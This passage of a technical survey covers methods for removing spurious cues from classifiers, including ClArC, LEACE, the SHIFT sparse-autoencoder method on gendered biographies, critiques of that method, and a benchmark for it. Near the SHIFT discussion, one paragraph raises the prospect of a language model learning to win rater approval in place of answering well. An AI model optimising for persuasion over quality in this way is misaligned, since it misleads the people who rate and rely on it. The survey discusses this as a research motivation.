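Reactive ClArC first runs the network normally, then applies the projection only if a condition holds. The condition can be that the network predicted a class associated with the artifact, that a detector found the artifact, or both. An expert could also decide case by case whether to apply the projection. Inputs that don't meet the condition keep their original predictions.

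The next table gives accuracy on ISIC after correction for band-aids, skin markings and reflections. The first figure in each cell is for clean images, and the second is for test images that all have a reflection pasted on.

| Correction | ResNet18 | VGG16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% / 50.1% | 79.5% / 20.1% | 85.3% / 57.9% |
| Every input | 61.0% / 45.1% | 63.8% / 56.8% | 51.5% / 51.7% |
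| Certain predicted classes | 83.3% / 59.5% | 78.2% / 47.7% | 78.6% / 65.7% |
| Artifact detected | 83.0% / 46.2% | 79.2% / 27.6% | 83.5% / 59.8% |
| Both conditions | 83.0% / 50.3% | 79.2% / 27.4% | 84.4% / 63.0% |

Correcting every input severely reduced performance on clean images. EfficientNet's F1 score fell to 8.5%, which suggests it put nearly every image in the same class. The conditions prevented most of this damage, but also some of the benefit. For VGG16, correcting every input raised accuracy on images with reflections by 37 points, while requiring both conditions raised it by only 7. An image also goes uncorrected if the detector misses its artifact.

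Results on the synthetic birds were equally uneven. Applying the projection only when a detector found the green box raised ResNet18's accuracy on images containing the box from 12.1% to 97.0%, while its accuracy on clean images stayed at 97.6%. With VGG16 and EfficientNet, accuracy on images with the box was only 3.0%. The projection was ineffective in those networks, so choosing when to apply it could not help.

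Bareeva and colleagues compared their method with the uncorrected network and ordinary projection, but not with retraining on balanced data. In the closest comparison, Delzer and Bender found that RR-ClArC, a related method that fine-tunes the network, usually ranked below a method that adds counterexamples.

### Orthogonalised concept vectors

Instead of limiting when the projection applies, a developer can try to find a direction that overlaps less with other concepts. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, fit the directions for many concepts together. They add a penalty to the usual objective:

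L = L_CAV + α ‖CCᵀ − I‖²,

where each row of C is one concept's direction and I is the identity matrix. The entries of CCᵀ are the cosine similarities between directions, so the penalty is zero when every pair is at right angles. The first term keeps each direction aligned with its own concept, and α sets the balance. A very large α gives directions that are at right angles but no longer represent the concepts.

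In a set of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes, beards and mustaches often appear together, so directions fitted separately for "beard" and "mustache" were similar. The penalty made the directions almost perfectly orthogonal, and on average they still separated images with and without each concept nearly as well as before. Accuracy fell for some concepts, most of all "young", and rose for others.

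For the shortcut test, Erogullari and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair. They put a timestamp on 40% of the blond pictures and 0.5% of the others. To correlate a second artifact with the timestamp, they added a white box to 50% of the pictures with a timestamp and 10% of those without. Projecting out the ordinary timestamp direction slightly improved accuracy on test images that all had timestamps, but considerably reduced it on clean images. With the orthogonalised direction, the network was accurate on both sets. Heatmaps for the ordinary direction highlighted both the box and the timestamp, while those for the orthogonalised direction mainly highlighted the timestamp.

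The method needs labels for every concept the developer wants to protect. It also can't change how the network encodes the cue. If the estimated directions for the timestamp and an intended feature overlap only because the two appeared together in the examples, orthogonalising corrects a fitting error. But if the network encodes them 60 degrees apart, orthogonalising tilts the timestamp direction away from the timestamp's true effect. Projection then preserves the intended feature but leaves half of the timestamp's shift (cos 60° = 0.5), which now looks like a change in the intended feature.

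### Linear concept erasure

ClArC removes one direction, which may not remove the cue completely. Linear concept erasure requires that no linear classifier can predict the concept from the edited activations better than a constant guess.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a linear probe to predict the concept, projects out the direction that the probe uses, and trains a new probe on what remains. It repeats this until the probes can no longer predict the concept.

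Each round of projection can also remove information the classifier should keep. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, found that a trained probe gave weight to other features even in a setting designed to make it as easy as possible to learn only the concept's features. Projecting out the probe's direction therefore removes part of those other features, and the damage accumulates over many rounds.

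Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced the repeated probing with a single formula. They proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same with and without the concept. Equivalently, every activation must have zero covariance with the concept. For a single yes-or-no concept c, their edit reduces to

r(a) = a − d · [dᵀΣ⁻¹(a − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d],

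where d is the covariance of the activations with c, Σ is the activations' own covariance matrix and μ their mean. Taking the covariance of r(a) with c gives d − d = 0, as required. Of all the linear edits that meet the condition, including those that add a constant, this one changes the activations least on average.

If the activations are uncorrelated and have equal variance, Σ drops out and the formula becomes ClArC's projection, with d as the direction and the overall mean in place of the clean mean. *MidSteer* (2026) proves the same link for steering, which edits a model's behaviour by changing activations along a concept direction.

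Belrose and colleagues compared INLP and LEACE by erasing information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the language model BERT. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, but a probe could still predict the part of speech better than always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions.

They also erased gender from BERT's representations of the biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues collected. Accuracy at predicting occupation fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the gender gap, a typical difference between men and women in how often the classifier correctly identifies an occupation, fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the occupation classifier on the erased representations, accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but the gap rose to 0.158, which undid about two thirds of the improvement. Erasure makes the average representations of men and women equal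 over all occupations combined, so differences within an occupation can remain, and a refitted classifier can use them.

### When the cue matches the label

Erasure fails completely in an ambiguous training set. If the cue c equals the label y in every example, then

Cov(a, c) = Cov(a, y),

and setting one to zero sets the other to zero. No linear classifier trained on the erased activations can then predict the label better than a constant guess.

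Suppose a layer has one activation for cloudy lungs and one for a tag. Every pneumonia scan gives (1, 1) and every healthy scan gives (0, 0), so the covariance points along (1, 1). Erasing that direction moves all the training scans to (0.5, 0.5). A pneumonia scan without a tag would stay at (1, 0) and a healthy scan with one at (0, 1), so the information that separates them survives, but the training set has no such scans from which a classifier could learn which point means pneumonia.

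The developer therefore has to fit the cue's direction on other data, in which the cue varies while the diagnosis stays the same. Pairs of images with and without a pasted cue would work and need no diagnostic labels. In the example, they would give the direction (0, 1), and projecting it out would leave the lung information intact.

A strong but imperfect association causes a milder form of the problem. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied chest tubes and collapsed lungs in 19,237 X-rays. They were concerned with privacy, since hospitals may want to share image representations without revealing past treatment, but the tube is also a known shortcut for classifiers. About 88% of the X-rays with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

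LEACE forces any linear score to have the same average with and without a tube, although the first group contains far more collapsed lungs. Suppose the score is one point higher for a collapsed lung than for an intact one, whether or not there is a tube. The averages can match only if a tube lowers the score by 0.77:

| X-ray | Share of X-rays with the same tube status | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, no tube | 11% | 1 |
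| Intact lung, no tube | 89% | 0 |
| Collapsed lung, tube | 88% | 0.23 |
| Intact lung, tube | 12% | −0.77 |

Both groups now average 0.11, but the classifier treats a tube as evidence against a collapsed lung. He and colleagues observed this reversal in real data. A linear classifier trained on the erased representations had an AUC of 0.731, compared with 0.907 before erasure, and treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones. Performance on X-rays without tubes also fell, from 0.886 to 0.808.

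Their alternative, task-conditional LEACE, removes the covariance with the tube label separately for X-rays with and without a collapsed lung. After this edit, the AUC was 0.865 overall and 0.854 on X-rays without tubes. Fitting the edit requires data labelled for both tubes and collapsed lungs, with enough examples of every combination. Only about 170 X-rays showed a tube without a collapsed lung, so the estimate for that group was poor, and an ambiguous training set would contain no such X-rays.

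He and colleagues also discuss SPLINCE, an earlier variant that removes the covariance with the concept while preserving the covariance with the label. This is impossible when the two covariances point in the same direction, as they do in an ambiguous set. Even when it is possible, a linear classifier retrained without a penalty on its weights makes the same predictions after SPLINCE as after LEACE.

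### What a nonlinear reader can still recover

A nonlinear classifier can detect a concept even when the average activations with and without it are equal. For example, suppose an activation is always 0 without the concept and is equally often 1 or −1 with it. Both averages are 0, but the squared activation is 1 with the concept and 0 without it. The layers after the edit in a deep network are usually nonlinear, so they may still be able to use the concept.

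He and colleagues measured this with 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs and four image networks. After LEACE, new linear classifiers could barely detect the erased attribute in held-out images, with AUCs of 0.54 to 0.55, but small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. In the X-rays, a classifier given the diagnosis could still detect tubes after erasure. The AUC fell from 0.870 to 0.771 with LEACE and to 0.767 with the task-conditional version. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical edit can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging other information, unless the person making the edit knows in detail how the data arose.

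Their partial remedy, concept scrubbing, applies LEACE at every layer. It fits the edits in order, because each one changes the activations that later layers receive. They tested it by erasing parts of speech from language models and measuring the models' error in predicting text. For LLaMA 7B, the error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing random directions left it at 0.69. A simpler method that ignores correlations between activations raised it to 3.24, evidently because it removed much more than parts of speech. Belrose and colleagues had not yet tried scrubbing narrower concepts, as removing most spurious features would require.

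## Ablating gender features in a profession classifier

Linear erasure fails on an ambiguous training set because the direction that separates the labels also separates the values of the cue. Marks and colleagues avoided this problem with SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), which uses directions that a separate network has learned from ordinary text, without any labels. A person then decides which of those directions the classifier should not use. Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on the biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues collected.

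### A classifier that learned gender

The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender matched profession in every example. The balanced test set contained equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. The aim was a classifier that did well on the balanced set, using labels only from the training set.

Marks and colleagues built classifiers from two language models, Pythia-70M (70 million parameters, six layers) and the much larger Gemma-2-2B (26 layers), without changing the models' weights. They averaged one layer's activations over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each biography, then fitted a logistic regression, called the classification head, to predict the profession from these averages.

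For Pythia, they read the activations from layer 4 (counting from zero), the next-to-last layer, because accuracy on the ambiguous data was highest there. For Gemma, many layers did equally well on that measure, so they used the balanced set for this one choice. They picked layer 22 because the classifier generalised worst there, which left the most room for improvement.

The Pythia classifier got the profession right for 61.9% of the balanced biographies. If "nurse" counts as a guess of "woman" and "professor" as a guess of "man", it got the gender right for 87.4%. These two figures determine how it did on biographies that fit the training pattern and on those that break it. Let A be its accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and B its accuracy on female professors and male nurses. On the second kind of biography, a correct profession is always an incorrect gender, so

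profession accuracy = (A + B) / 2 and gender accuracy = (A + 100 − B) / 2.

Solving these gives A = 99.3% and B = 24.5%. The classifier was almost always right when gender and profession were paired as in training, and wrong about three-quarters of the time when they were not.

### Splitting activations into sparse features

To find out what the classifier was using, one could look at its individual neurons, meaning single activations in a layer. But a neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction has one recognisable meaning. It splits an activation vector x into

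x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x).

Each vᵢ is a dictionary direction of length 1, and its activation fᵢ(x) measures how strongly that direction is present in x. The activation is never negative, and it is zero for most directions. The vector b is constant, and ε(x) is the error, the part of x that the dictionary fails to reproduce. A direction together with its activation is a sparse feature.

Suppose a layer has only two activations and x = (3.1, 2.9). A feature for "she" has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and activation 2, so it contributes (1.2, 1.6). A feature for hospitals has the direction (1, 0) and activation 1.5, so it contributes (1.5, 0). Adding b = (0.3, 1.2) to these contributions gives (3.0, 2.8), which leaves an error of (0.1, 0.1). Ablating the "she" feature means subtracting its contribution and keeping everything else, including the error. The later layers then receive (1.9, 1.3).

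Ablating a sparse feature has an effect only when the feature is active, and then it removes only the amount the autoencoder attributed to that feature. The projections in the previous section instead set the component along a direction to the same value for every input.

For Pythia, Marks and colleagues trained their own autoencoders to minimise

‖x − x̂‖ + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x),

where x̂ is the reconstruction without the error, and λ was 0.1. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second keeps most of the features at zero. They trained one autoencoder on the embeddings, which are the vectors the model looks up for each token before it takes any context into account. They trained three more for each of the six layers: one on the output of the attention step, which moves information between tokens, one on the output of the step that processes each token separately, and one on the running total that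 each layer passes on. Every dictionary had 64 times as many directions as the layer had activations. Each autoencoder saw about 2 billion tokens from the Pile, a large collection of general text. For Gemma, they used ready-made dictionaries from a public collection called Gemma Scope, which they did not use for the embeddings.

This approach can succeed where linear erasure fails, probably because the autoencoder is trained on general text. In the ambiguous biographies, "she" and nursing always occur together, so the two directions can't be distinguished from that data. In general text, "she" often appears without nurses, so training favors giving each its own direction.

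SHIFT doesn't remove the error term, so any gender information in it would still reach the classification head. Pythia's dictionaries left between 1% and 17% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer, and nobody can read this error as a list of concepts. The model can also rely heavily on it. When Marks and colleagues studied how Pythia matches verbs to subjects, deleting the errors from the residual stream severely disrupted the model's performance.

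### Estimating the effect of each feature

The exact way to measure a feature's effect is to ablate it and run the model again. Let m(x) be the classifier's loss on biography x, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct profession. The effect of a feature with activation a is

E = m(x with a set to 0) − m(x).

A positive value means that the classifier does worse without the feature. Measuring this exactly would take a separate run for each active feature, and a single biography can activate thousands. A gradient provides an estimate for all of them at once:

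E ≈ −a · ∂m/∂a.

This estimate assumes that the loss keeps changing at the same rate as the feature's activation falls to zero. Suppose that the probability of "nurse" is σ(2a − 1), where σ is the logistic function and a is the activation of a "she" feature. In one nurse's biography, a = 2, so the probability is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05. Without the feature, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31, a true effect of 1.26. But the gradient of the loss at a = 2 is only −0.095, so the estimate is 2 × 0.095 = 0.19. The estimate is far too low because the probability is already close to 1 at a = 2, where a small change in the feature hardly affects the loss.

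Marks and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over ten points between zero and the actual activation, a technique based on integrated gradients:

E ≈ −a · (1/10) Σₖ ∂m/∂a evaluated at ka/10, for k = 0, 1, …, 9.

In the example this gives 1.40, much closer to the true 1.26. It also needs far more computation, with ten gradient calculations for each stage of the network instead of a single one for all the features. In the paper's checks on verb agreement, the plain gradient was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the earliest parts of the network. Those parts also handle specific words, so the correction matters for a cue like "she".

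They summed each feature's effect over all the tokens in a biography, averaged these sums over the ambiguous set, and kept the features whose average exceeded a threshold. They kept 67 features for Pythia, using a threshold of 0.1, and 46 for Gemma.

In the ambiguous set, "she" and "nursing" both help to predict the label, so ablating either can raise the loss. Because a large effect doesn't show that a feature is spurious, a person has to judge which features are.

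### The four steps of SHIFT

The whole procedure is as follows:

1. Estimate the effect of each sparse feature on the classifier's accuracy, using only the ambiguous training set, and list the features with the largest effects.
2. Inspect each feature on the list and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the irrelevant features on every input.
4. Optionally, train the repaired classifier further on the same ambiguous set.

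For the second step, Marks and colleagues looked at the passages of general text that activated each feature most strongly and the words it made the language model more likely to produce. One feature was active on words about women in women's biographies and promoted words such as "husband" and "née", so they ablated it. Another was active on "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse), so they kept it. Many of the features detected gendered pronouns or names. They judged 55 of Pythia's 67 features and 43 of Gemma's 46 irrelevant.

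This step is possible only if people can understand the features. In a separate study, Marks and colleagues asked machine learning researchers interested in AI safety to rate from 0 to 100 how interpretable various components of Pythia were. The 30 sparse features with the largest effects on the biography task averaged 81.5, compared with 52.8 for randomly chosen sparse features and 36.0 for the 30 neurons with the largest effects. Marks and colleagues had also planned to run SHIFT on neurons, but gave up because they could interpret essentially none of them.

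### Accuracy after the repair

Marks and colleagues compared SHIFT with several other methods. Concept bottleneck probing, adapted from a method for medical images, builds a small bottleneck out of words:

1. A person lists 20 keywords related to the professions, such as "patient", "surgery", "tenure" and "dissertation".
2. The language model processes each keyword. Its activations, minus the average over all the keywords, give a concept vector cᵢ.
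3. Each biography gets 20 scores, the cosine similarities between its averaged activations and the concept vectors.
4. A logistic regression learns to predict the profession from these scores alone, using the ambiguous set.

Like SHIFT, this method needs no labelled examples that separate gender from profession. Here the person names what the classifier may use, whereas in SHIFT the person rejects what it should not use.

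Two further comparisons, called skylines, use information unavailable to a developer with only the ambiguous set. The feature skyline ablates the sparse features that contribute most to gender accuracy on the balanced set, and the neuron skyline does the same with neurons. Both remove as many components as SHIFT does. In the table, "random features" means ablating the same number of randomly chosen sparse features, and "balanced training" means training a classifier on the balanced data with correct labels. All figures are percentages on balanced data. The ideal gender accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

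| Method | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random features | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
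| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Balanced training | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

With retraining, SHIFT matched the profession accuracy of training on balanced data, but its worst-group accuracy was 2.9 points lower on Pythia and 0.2 points lower on Gemma. By the formulas above, the gap in profession accuracy between biographies that fit the training pattern and those that break it is twice the distance of gender accuracy from 50%. For Pythia, this gap fell from about 75 points to 8 after ablation and 4 after retraining.

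Concept bottleneck probing did surprisingly well for a method that needs only 20 keywords and no autoencoder. On Gemma, it was far better than SHIFT without retraining, and its worst-group accuracy was only about 6 points below SHIFT with retraining. On Pythia, it left a 20-point gap between the two kinds of biography. Leakage could explain the gap. If the model's internal representation of "nurse" also encodes female gender, a woman's biography will resemble it more than a man's, even if both describe the same career.

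The neuron skyline did much worse than SHIFT, although it had access to the balanced set. Marks and colleagues explain that the neurons most involved in predicting gender also help to predict profession, so ablating them damages both predictions. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the neuron method because it ablates the same number of neurons as sparse features. On the verb agreement task, 100 sparse features and errors accounted for most of Pythia's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Ablating 55 neurons may therefore remove much less of the model's use of gender than ablating 55 sparse features.

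### Why retraining on the ambiguous set helps

Retraining on data in which gender still matched profession didn't make the classifier rely on gender again, because Marks and colleagues retrained only the classification head and kept the irrelevant features ablated throughout. With most of the gender information removed from the activations, the head was left with mainly information about the profession to predict the labels.

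Ablation alone leaves the old head in place, with weights that suit the old activations. Suppose that g is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, that p is 1 for a biography about nursing and 0 for one about academia, and that the head predicts "nurse" if

3g + p − 2 > 0.

This classifies every male professor and female nurse correctly, and every female professor and male nurse incorrectly. Ablating g leaves p − 2, which is −1 for nurses and −2 for professors. The score now depends only on profession, but it is always negative, so the classifier labels everyone a professor. Refitting the head on the ambiguous set might give 4p − 2, which classifies all four groups correctly.

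Something similar seems to have happened with Gemma. After ablation, its gender accuracy was 51.5%, so it had almost stopped using gender, but its worst-group accuracy was only 50.0%. Together with its profession accuracy of 76.0%, these figures imply that it was about 99% accurate on the other group that breaks the training pattern, so it evidently favoured one profession regardless of gender. Refitting the head raised worst-group accuracy to 92.9% and barely changed gender accuracy.

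On Pythia, the ablation itself brought most of the improvement in profession accuracy, raising it by 26.6 points, and retraining added another 4.6.

Retraining can do harm if the ablation is incomplete. Gender still predicts the ambiguous labels as well as it did before, so the head will use any gender information that survives in the error term or in features too weak to be listed. When Enouen and Galhotra's users deleted background concepts from a bottleneck, ordinary retraining brought in other background concepts they had not reviewed. The biography classifiers apparently had little gender information left to use. A developer without balanced data could not check this directly, but could list the features again after retraining and look for new ones related to gender.

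### How much the person's judgement mattered

SHIFT without retraining and the feature skyline had the same profession accuracy on Pythia. Marks and colleagues conclude that their judgements about which features to remove were optimal or nearly so. The match is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because both methods removed 55 features from the same list of 67. Any two selections of that size share at least 43 features, so similar results were likely.

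SHIFT's higher worst-group accuracy (76.0%, compared with the skyline's 62.9%) doesn't settle the matter either. If the four groups are equally large, the skyline's other two figures imply that no group scored below about 68%, which contradicts the 62.9%. That figure may come from a different sample of biographies, or it may be a mistake.

The test with random features has a similar limitation. It shows that the features on the list matter, but not that the person chose well among them. Choosing 55 of the 67 listed features at random would remove about 45 of the gender-related ones on average, which should have a large effect. The random ablations changed almost nothing, so their features must have come from the full dictionaries, where most features have nothing to do with the biographies.

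A stricter control would ablate every feature on the list, relevant or not, and then retrain the head. This would resemble Ross and colleagues' find-another-explanation procedure, applied to internal features instead of pixels. The control would be especially informative for Gemma, where the person kept only three of the 46 features. If it did as well as SHIFT, the list and the retraining would account for most of SHIFT's effect.

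The people who judged the features had also designed the experiment, so they knew that gender was the spurious feature. SHIFT doesn't require this knowledge, but the experiment didn't test whether someone without it would have rejected the same 55 features, though a list full of pronouns and women's names would make most people suspicious. Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran such a test for concept bottlenecks.

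### Deleting the words instead

The Alignment Forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that this task is too easy to validate the method. It focuses on Pythia and splits the 55 ablated features into 10 from the embedding dictionary and 45 from later parts of the model. The embedding features can respond only to individual tokens such as "she", because embeddings contain no context.

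The post then tries a repair that needs no sparse autoencoder, deleting gendered pronouns, possessives and titles from the biographies and training a new head on the ambiguous set. The table combines the post's results with those of Marks and colleagues.

| Repair on Pythia | Layer the head reads | Profession accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| Ablating the 10 embedding features | 4 | 85.6% | 72.3% |
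| Ablating the 45 other features | 4 | 84.0% | 58.5% |
| Ablating all 55 | 4 | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Ablating all 55, then retraining the head | 4 | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Deleting gendered words, new head | 4 | 86.5% | – |
| Deleting gendered words, new head | 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |

Ablating only the ten embedding features raises profession accuracy by 23.7 points, compared with 22.1 for the other 45 and 26.6 for all 55. The separate gains add up to far more than the combined gain, so the two groups must carry largely the same information, as expected if the later features mostly pass on which gendered words the biography contained. Ablating the embedding features works about as well on average as ablating the later ones, and considerably better for the worst group.

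Deleting the words matches the accuracy of SHIFT with retraining if the new head reads layer 1. At layer 4, the layer SHIFT used, accuracy is 6.6 points lower than SHIFT's, even though both methods fit a new head. This may be because the post's list of deleted words covers fewer cues. It omits names and words such as "husband", whereas some of the features that Marks and colleagues ablated respond to women's names. Another possible reason is that by layer 4 the model has had more layers in which to infer a person's gender from the remaining words. The post doesn't test either explanation.

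The choice of layer affects how fair the comparison is. A developer who has only the ambiguous set can't tell that a head on layer 1 generalises better than one on layer 4, and Marks and colleagues chose Pythia's layer without looking at the balanced set. But SHIFT might also do better at layer 1, which the post doesn't test. The results show that word deletion can match SHIFT on this task, but a developer might not have found the settings it needs to do so.

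The post also removes most of the language model, training a classifier on only the average of the embeddings. It takes these from a different model because Pythia's worked less well. The classifier therefore uses the words in a biography but not their order. With the gendered words deleted, a classifier trained on the ambiguous set reached 92.7% on balanced biographies. One trained on balanced data with those words left in reached 89%, though according to the post, which one scores higher may depend on the random seed.

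Nurses and professors are easy to tell apart because their biographies use different vocabularies. Any method that removes a few gendered words but keeps "hospital" and "university" is likely to do well. The task is also easier than the original 28-occupation task, where deleting names, pronouns and titles left large gender gaps. Success on nurses and professors is therefore weak evidence that SHIFT could remove a cue that depends on context, such as sarcasm or an author's level of confidence.

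This criticism matters beyond the one experiment because there were few other demonstrations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) lists the SHIFT result as one of only three examples of sparse autoencoders helping with a practical task of this kind. It adds that each of the three studies examines a single case in detail and their baselines vary in rigour.

### What the critique leaves standing

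The post concludes that the dataset can't show whether SHIFT is a good method, not that SHIFT is a bad one. A commenter on the post distinguishes whether SHIFT works as intended from whether it beats simpler methods. On the first question, the commenter points out that SHIFT could have failed because the ablations left enough gender information for the retrained head to recover, but it did not fail in that way. On the second, the commenter accepts that SHIFT does not beat simpler methods on this task.

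The same comment raises the possibility that SHIFT worked only because it was effectively an indirect way of deleting words, in which case it would fail wherever word deletion fails. The results from features outside the embeddings are slight evidence against this. Ablating the 45 later features took Pythia's profession accuracy to 84.0%, and the repair of Gemma didn't change the embeddings. But a feature in a later layer can respond mainly to a single word, and many of the features on Pythia's list did little more than detect pronouns or names. The comment calls this very weak evidence that SHIFT would work more generally, and says that only tests on other tasks can settle the question.

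It also points to an advantage of SHIFT over deletion. Deleting words requires already knowing that gender is the problem, but someone using SHIFT could discover this from the list of features.

Marks, the SHIFT paper's first author, defended the experiment on different grounds in a comment on the same forum. He was not sure that interpretability helps discover spurious correlations. He was impressed that, once a developer knows about the correlation, SHIFT can remove it without any labelled data that isolates gender. He accepted that the success of word deletion showed "the task was easier than expected", and said this lowered his confidence that SHIFT would work on harder cues. But he did not think it weakened the argument that interpretability could solve a problem that almost no other technique can address.

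An earlier post by Marks, *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers* (2024), defines this problem more precisely. In the hard version, the developer has only examples from the ambiguous set. In the relaxed version, the developer also has unlabeled examples that would separate the two features. The biography experiment meets the hard condition, although interpreting the features required additional general text without profession labels.

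This sets SHIFT apart from most methods in the earlier sections. Group DRO and deep feature reweighting, for example, need labelled biographies of male nurses or female professors. But word deletion also meets the hard condition, since it needs only a list of words, and so does concept bottleneck probing. Marks's argument for preferring sparse features therefore applies only to cues that a developer can't write down as a list of words and that have no convenient examples.

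One such case, which Marks and colleagues had in mind, is a language model trained on people's ratings of its answers. In that data, behaving well and winning the rater's approval may predict the rating equally well. No one could separate the two by deleting words. Examples that separate them might also be hard to obtain, because a rater who can't tell a good answer from a merely persuasive one can't label them. SHIFT would still depend on a person recognising which features represent approval, which is likely much harder than recognising a feature for "she".

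For more ordinary cues, the missing examples may be easier to collect than a set of sparse autoencoders is to train. In this experiment, Marks and colleagues created the ambiguity by leaving the available biographies of male nurses and female professors out of the training set. A developer facing the same problem could have solved it by adding some of them.

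## Sparse-feature removal on other tasks and models

Marks and colleagues used SHIFT to remove gender from a classifier that distinguished nurses from professors. Deleting a few gendered words worked about as well, so it was unclear whether the method would work on harder cues, in larger models or on images. Researchers have since tried other autoencoders and language models, combined sparse features with penalties and fine-tuning, and adapted the idea to photographs. Several of these tests still use the task of distinguishing nurses from professors, and in most of them the researchers knew the cue in advance.

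### The Spurious Correlation Removal benchmark

SHIFT needs a person to read dozens of features, so it is slow to repeat. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated it to compare autoencoders. If an autoencoder represents gender and profession with separate sparse features, ablating the gender features should leave a classifier that still recognises professions. Their benchmark, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), has five steps:

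1. Take texts with two yes-or-no labels, and build a biased set in which the labels always match and a balanced set with all four combinations.
2. Train a linear classifier for the intended label on a language model's activations, using the biased set.
3. Rank the sparse features by their effect on this classifier and keep the top ones (50 in the main test).
4. Ask a language model which of these are unrelated to the intended label, and ablate them.
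5. Measure the classifier's accuracy on the balanced set.

The texts come from the biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues collected, labelled by profession and gender, and from Amazon reviews, labelled by product category and rating.

The effect in the third step is

I = (d · P)(ā₁ − ā₀),

where d is the feature's direction, P the classifier's weights, and ā₁ and ā₀ the feature's average activations on texts with and without the label. Suppose that d · P is 0.5 for a "she" feature that averages 2.0 in nurses' biographies and 0.2 in professors'. Its effect is 0.9. A feature for full stops with the same d · P but an average of 3.0 in both groups has an effect of zero.

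The judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. For each feature, it was given the five passages, from 10,000 web texts, that activated the feature most, and the five tokens the feature promoted most. It then rated how related the feature was to each concept, from 0 to 4. Karvonen and colleagues labelled 60 examples by hand and refined the judge's instructions where its ratings differed from theirs. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), reached 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. The judge tended to rate related features 0. When it wrongly rates a profession feature 0 for profession, the benchmark ablates a feature that the classifier should keep.

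The final score is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

S = (accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy).

For the SHIFT results in the previous section, this gives (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 for Pythia but only 0.30 for Gemma. Refitting the classification head would have raised Gemma's score to 1.0. Since the benchmark doesn't refit the head, a low score can mean either that gender is still present or that the old head no longer suits the activations.

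Karvonen and colleagues also tested a version that drops the judge and selects features by their effect on a second classifier trained to predict the cue. It is much faster, but it needs labels for the cue, which a developer using SHIFT may not have. Scores before and after filtering by the judge correlated at 0.81.

A companion measure, Targeted Probe Perturbation, works on datasets without paired labels. It ablates the features most relevant to one class, such as nurses, and checks whether the classifier for that class loses accuracy while the classifiers for other classes do not.

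### Which autoencoders score best

The standard autoencoder, the type that Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia, penalises the sum of the feature activations. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest activations, and a JumpReLU autoencoder sets every activation below a learned threshold to zero. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, Karvonen and colleagues found that both newer types clearly outscored the standard one and did best with 20 to 100 features active at a time. A single TopK autoencoder was enough for good results, whereas Marks and colleagues had used autoencoders throughout the model.

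On average, the autoencoders reached 85% of their final score in the first 10% of training. This suggests that cues such as gender are among the easier ones for an autoencoder to separate, and that high scores on them may not carry over to subtler cues.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, tested a newer design on the benchmark. Each sparse feature has an encoder direction w, which determines how strongly it responds to an activation, and a decoder direction v, which it adds to the reconstruction. Standard training leaves the relation between the two free, and many features end up with w · v near zero. If a single feature has to reconstruct an activation x = αv perfectly, then

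(w · αv)v = αv, so w · v = 1.

Aligned training imposes this condition on every feature. It also nearly eliminates features that never activate, which made up about 20% of a small standard dictionary.

On Pythia-160M, aligned autoencoders beat standard ones on the benchmark at every level of sparsity. On Gemma-2-2B, standard training was slightly better with up to about 110 active features, and aligned training was better above that, by a growing margin. The Gemma result does not fit Brzozowski and Chung's suggestion that alignment helps more when the autoencoder has to be selective, because an autoencoder with more active features is less selective. The advantage on Gemma is also outside the sparsity range where TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders scored best in the earlier study, so developers using very sparse dictionaries may gain little from alignment.

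### A faster search on three language models

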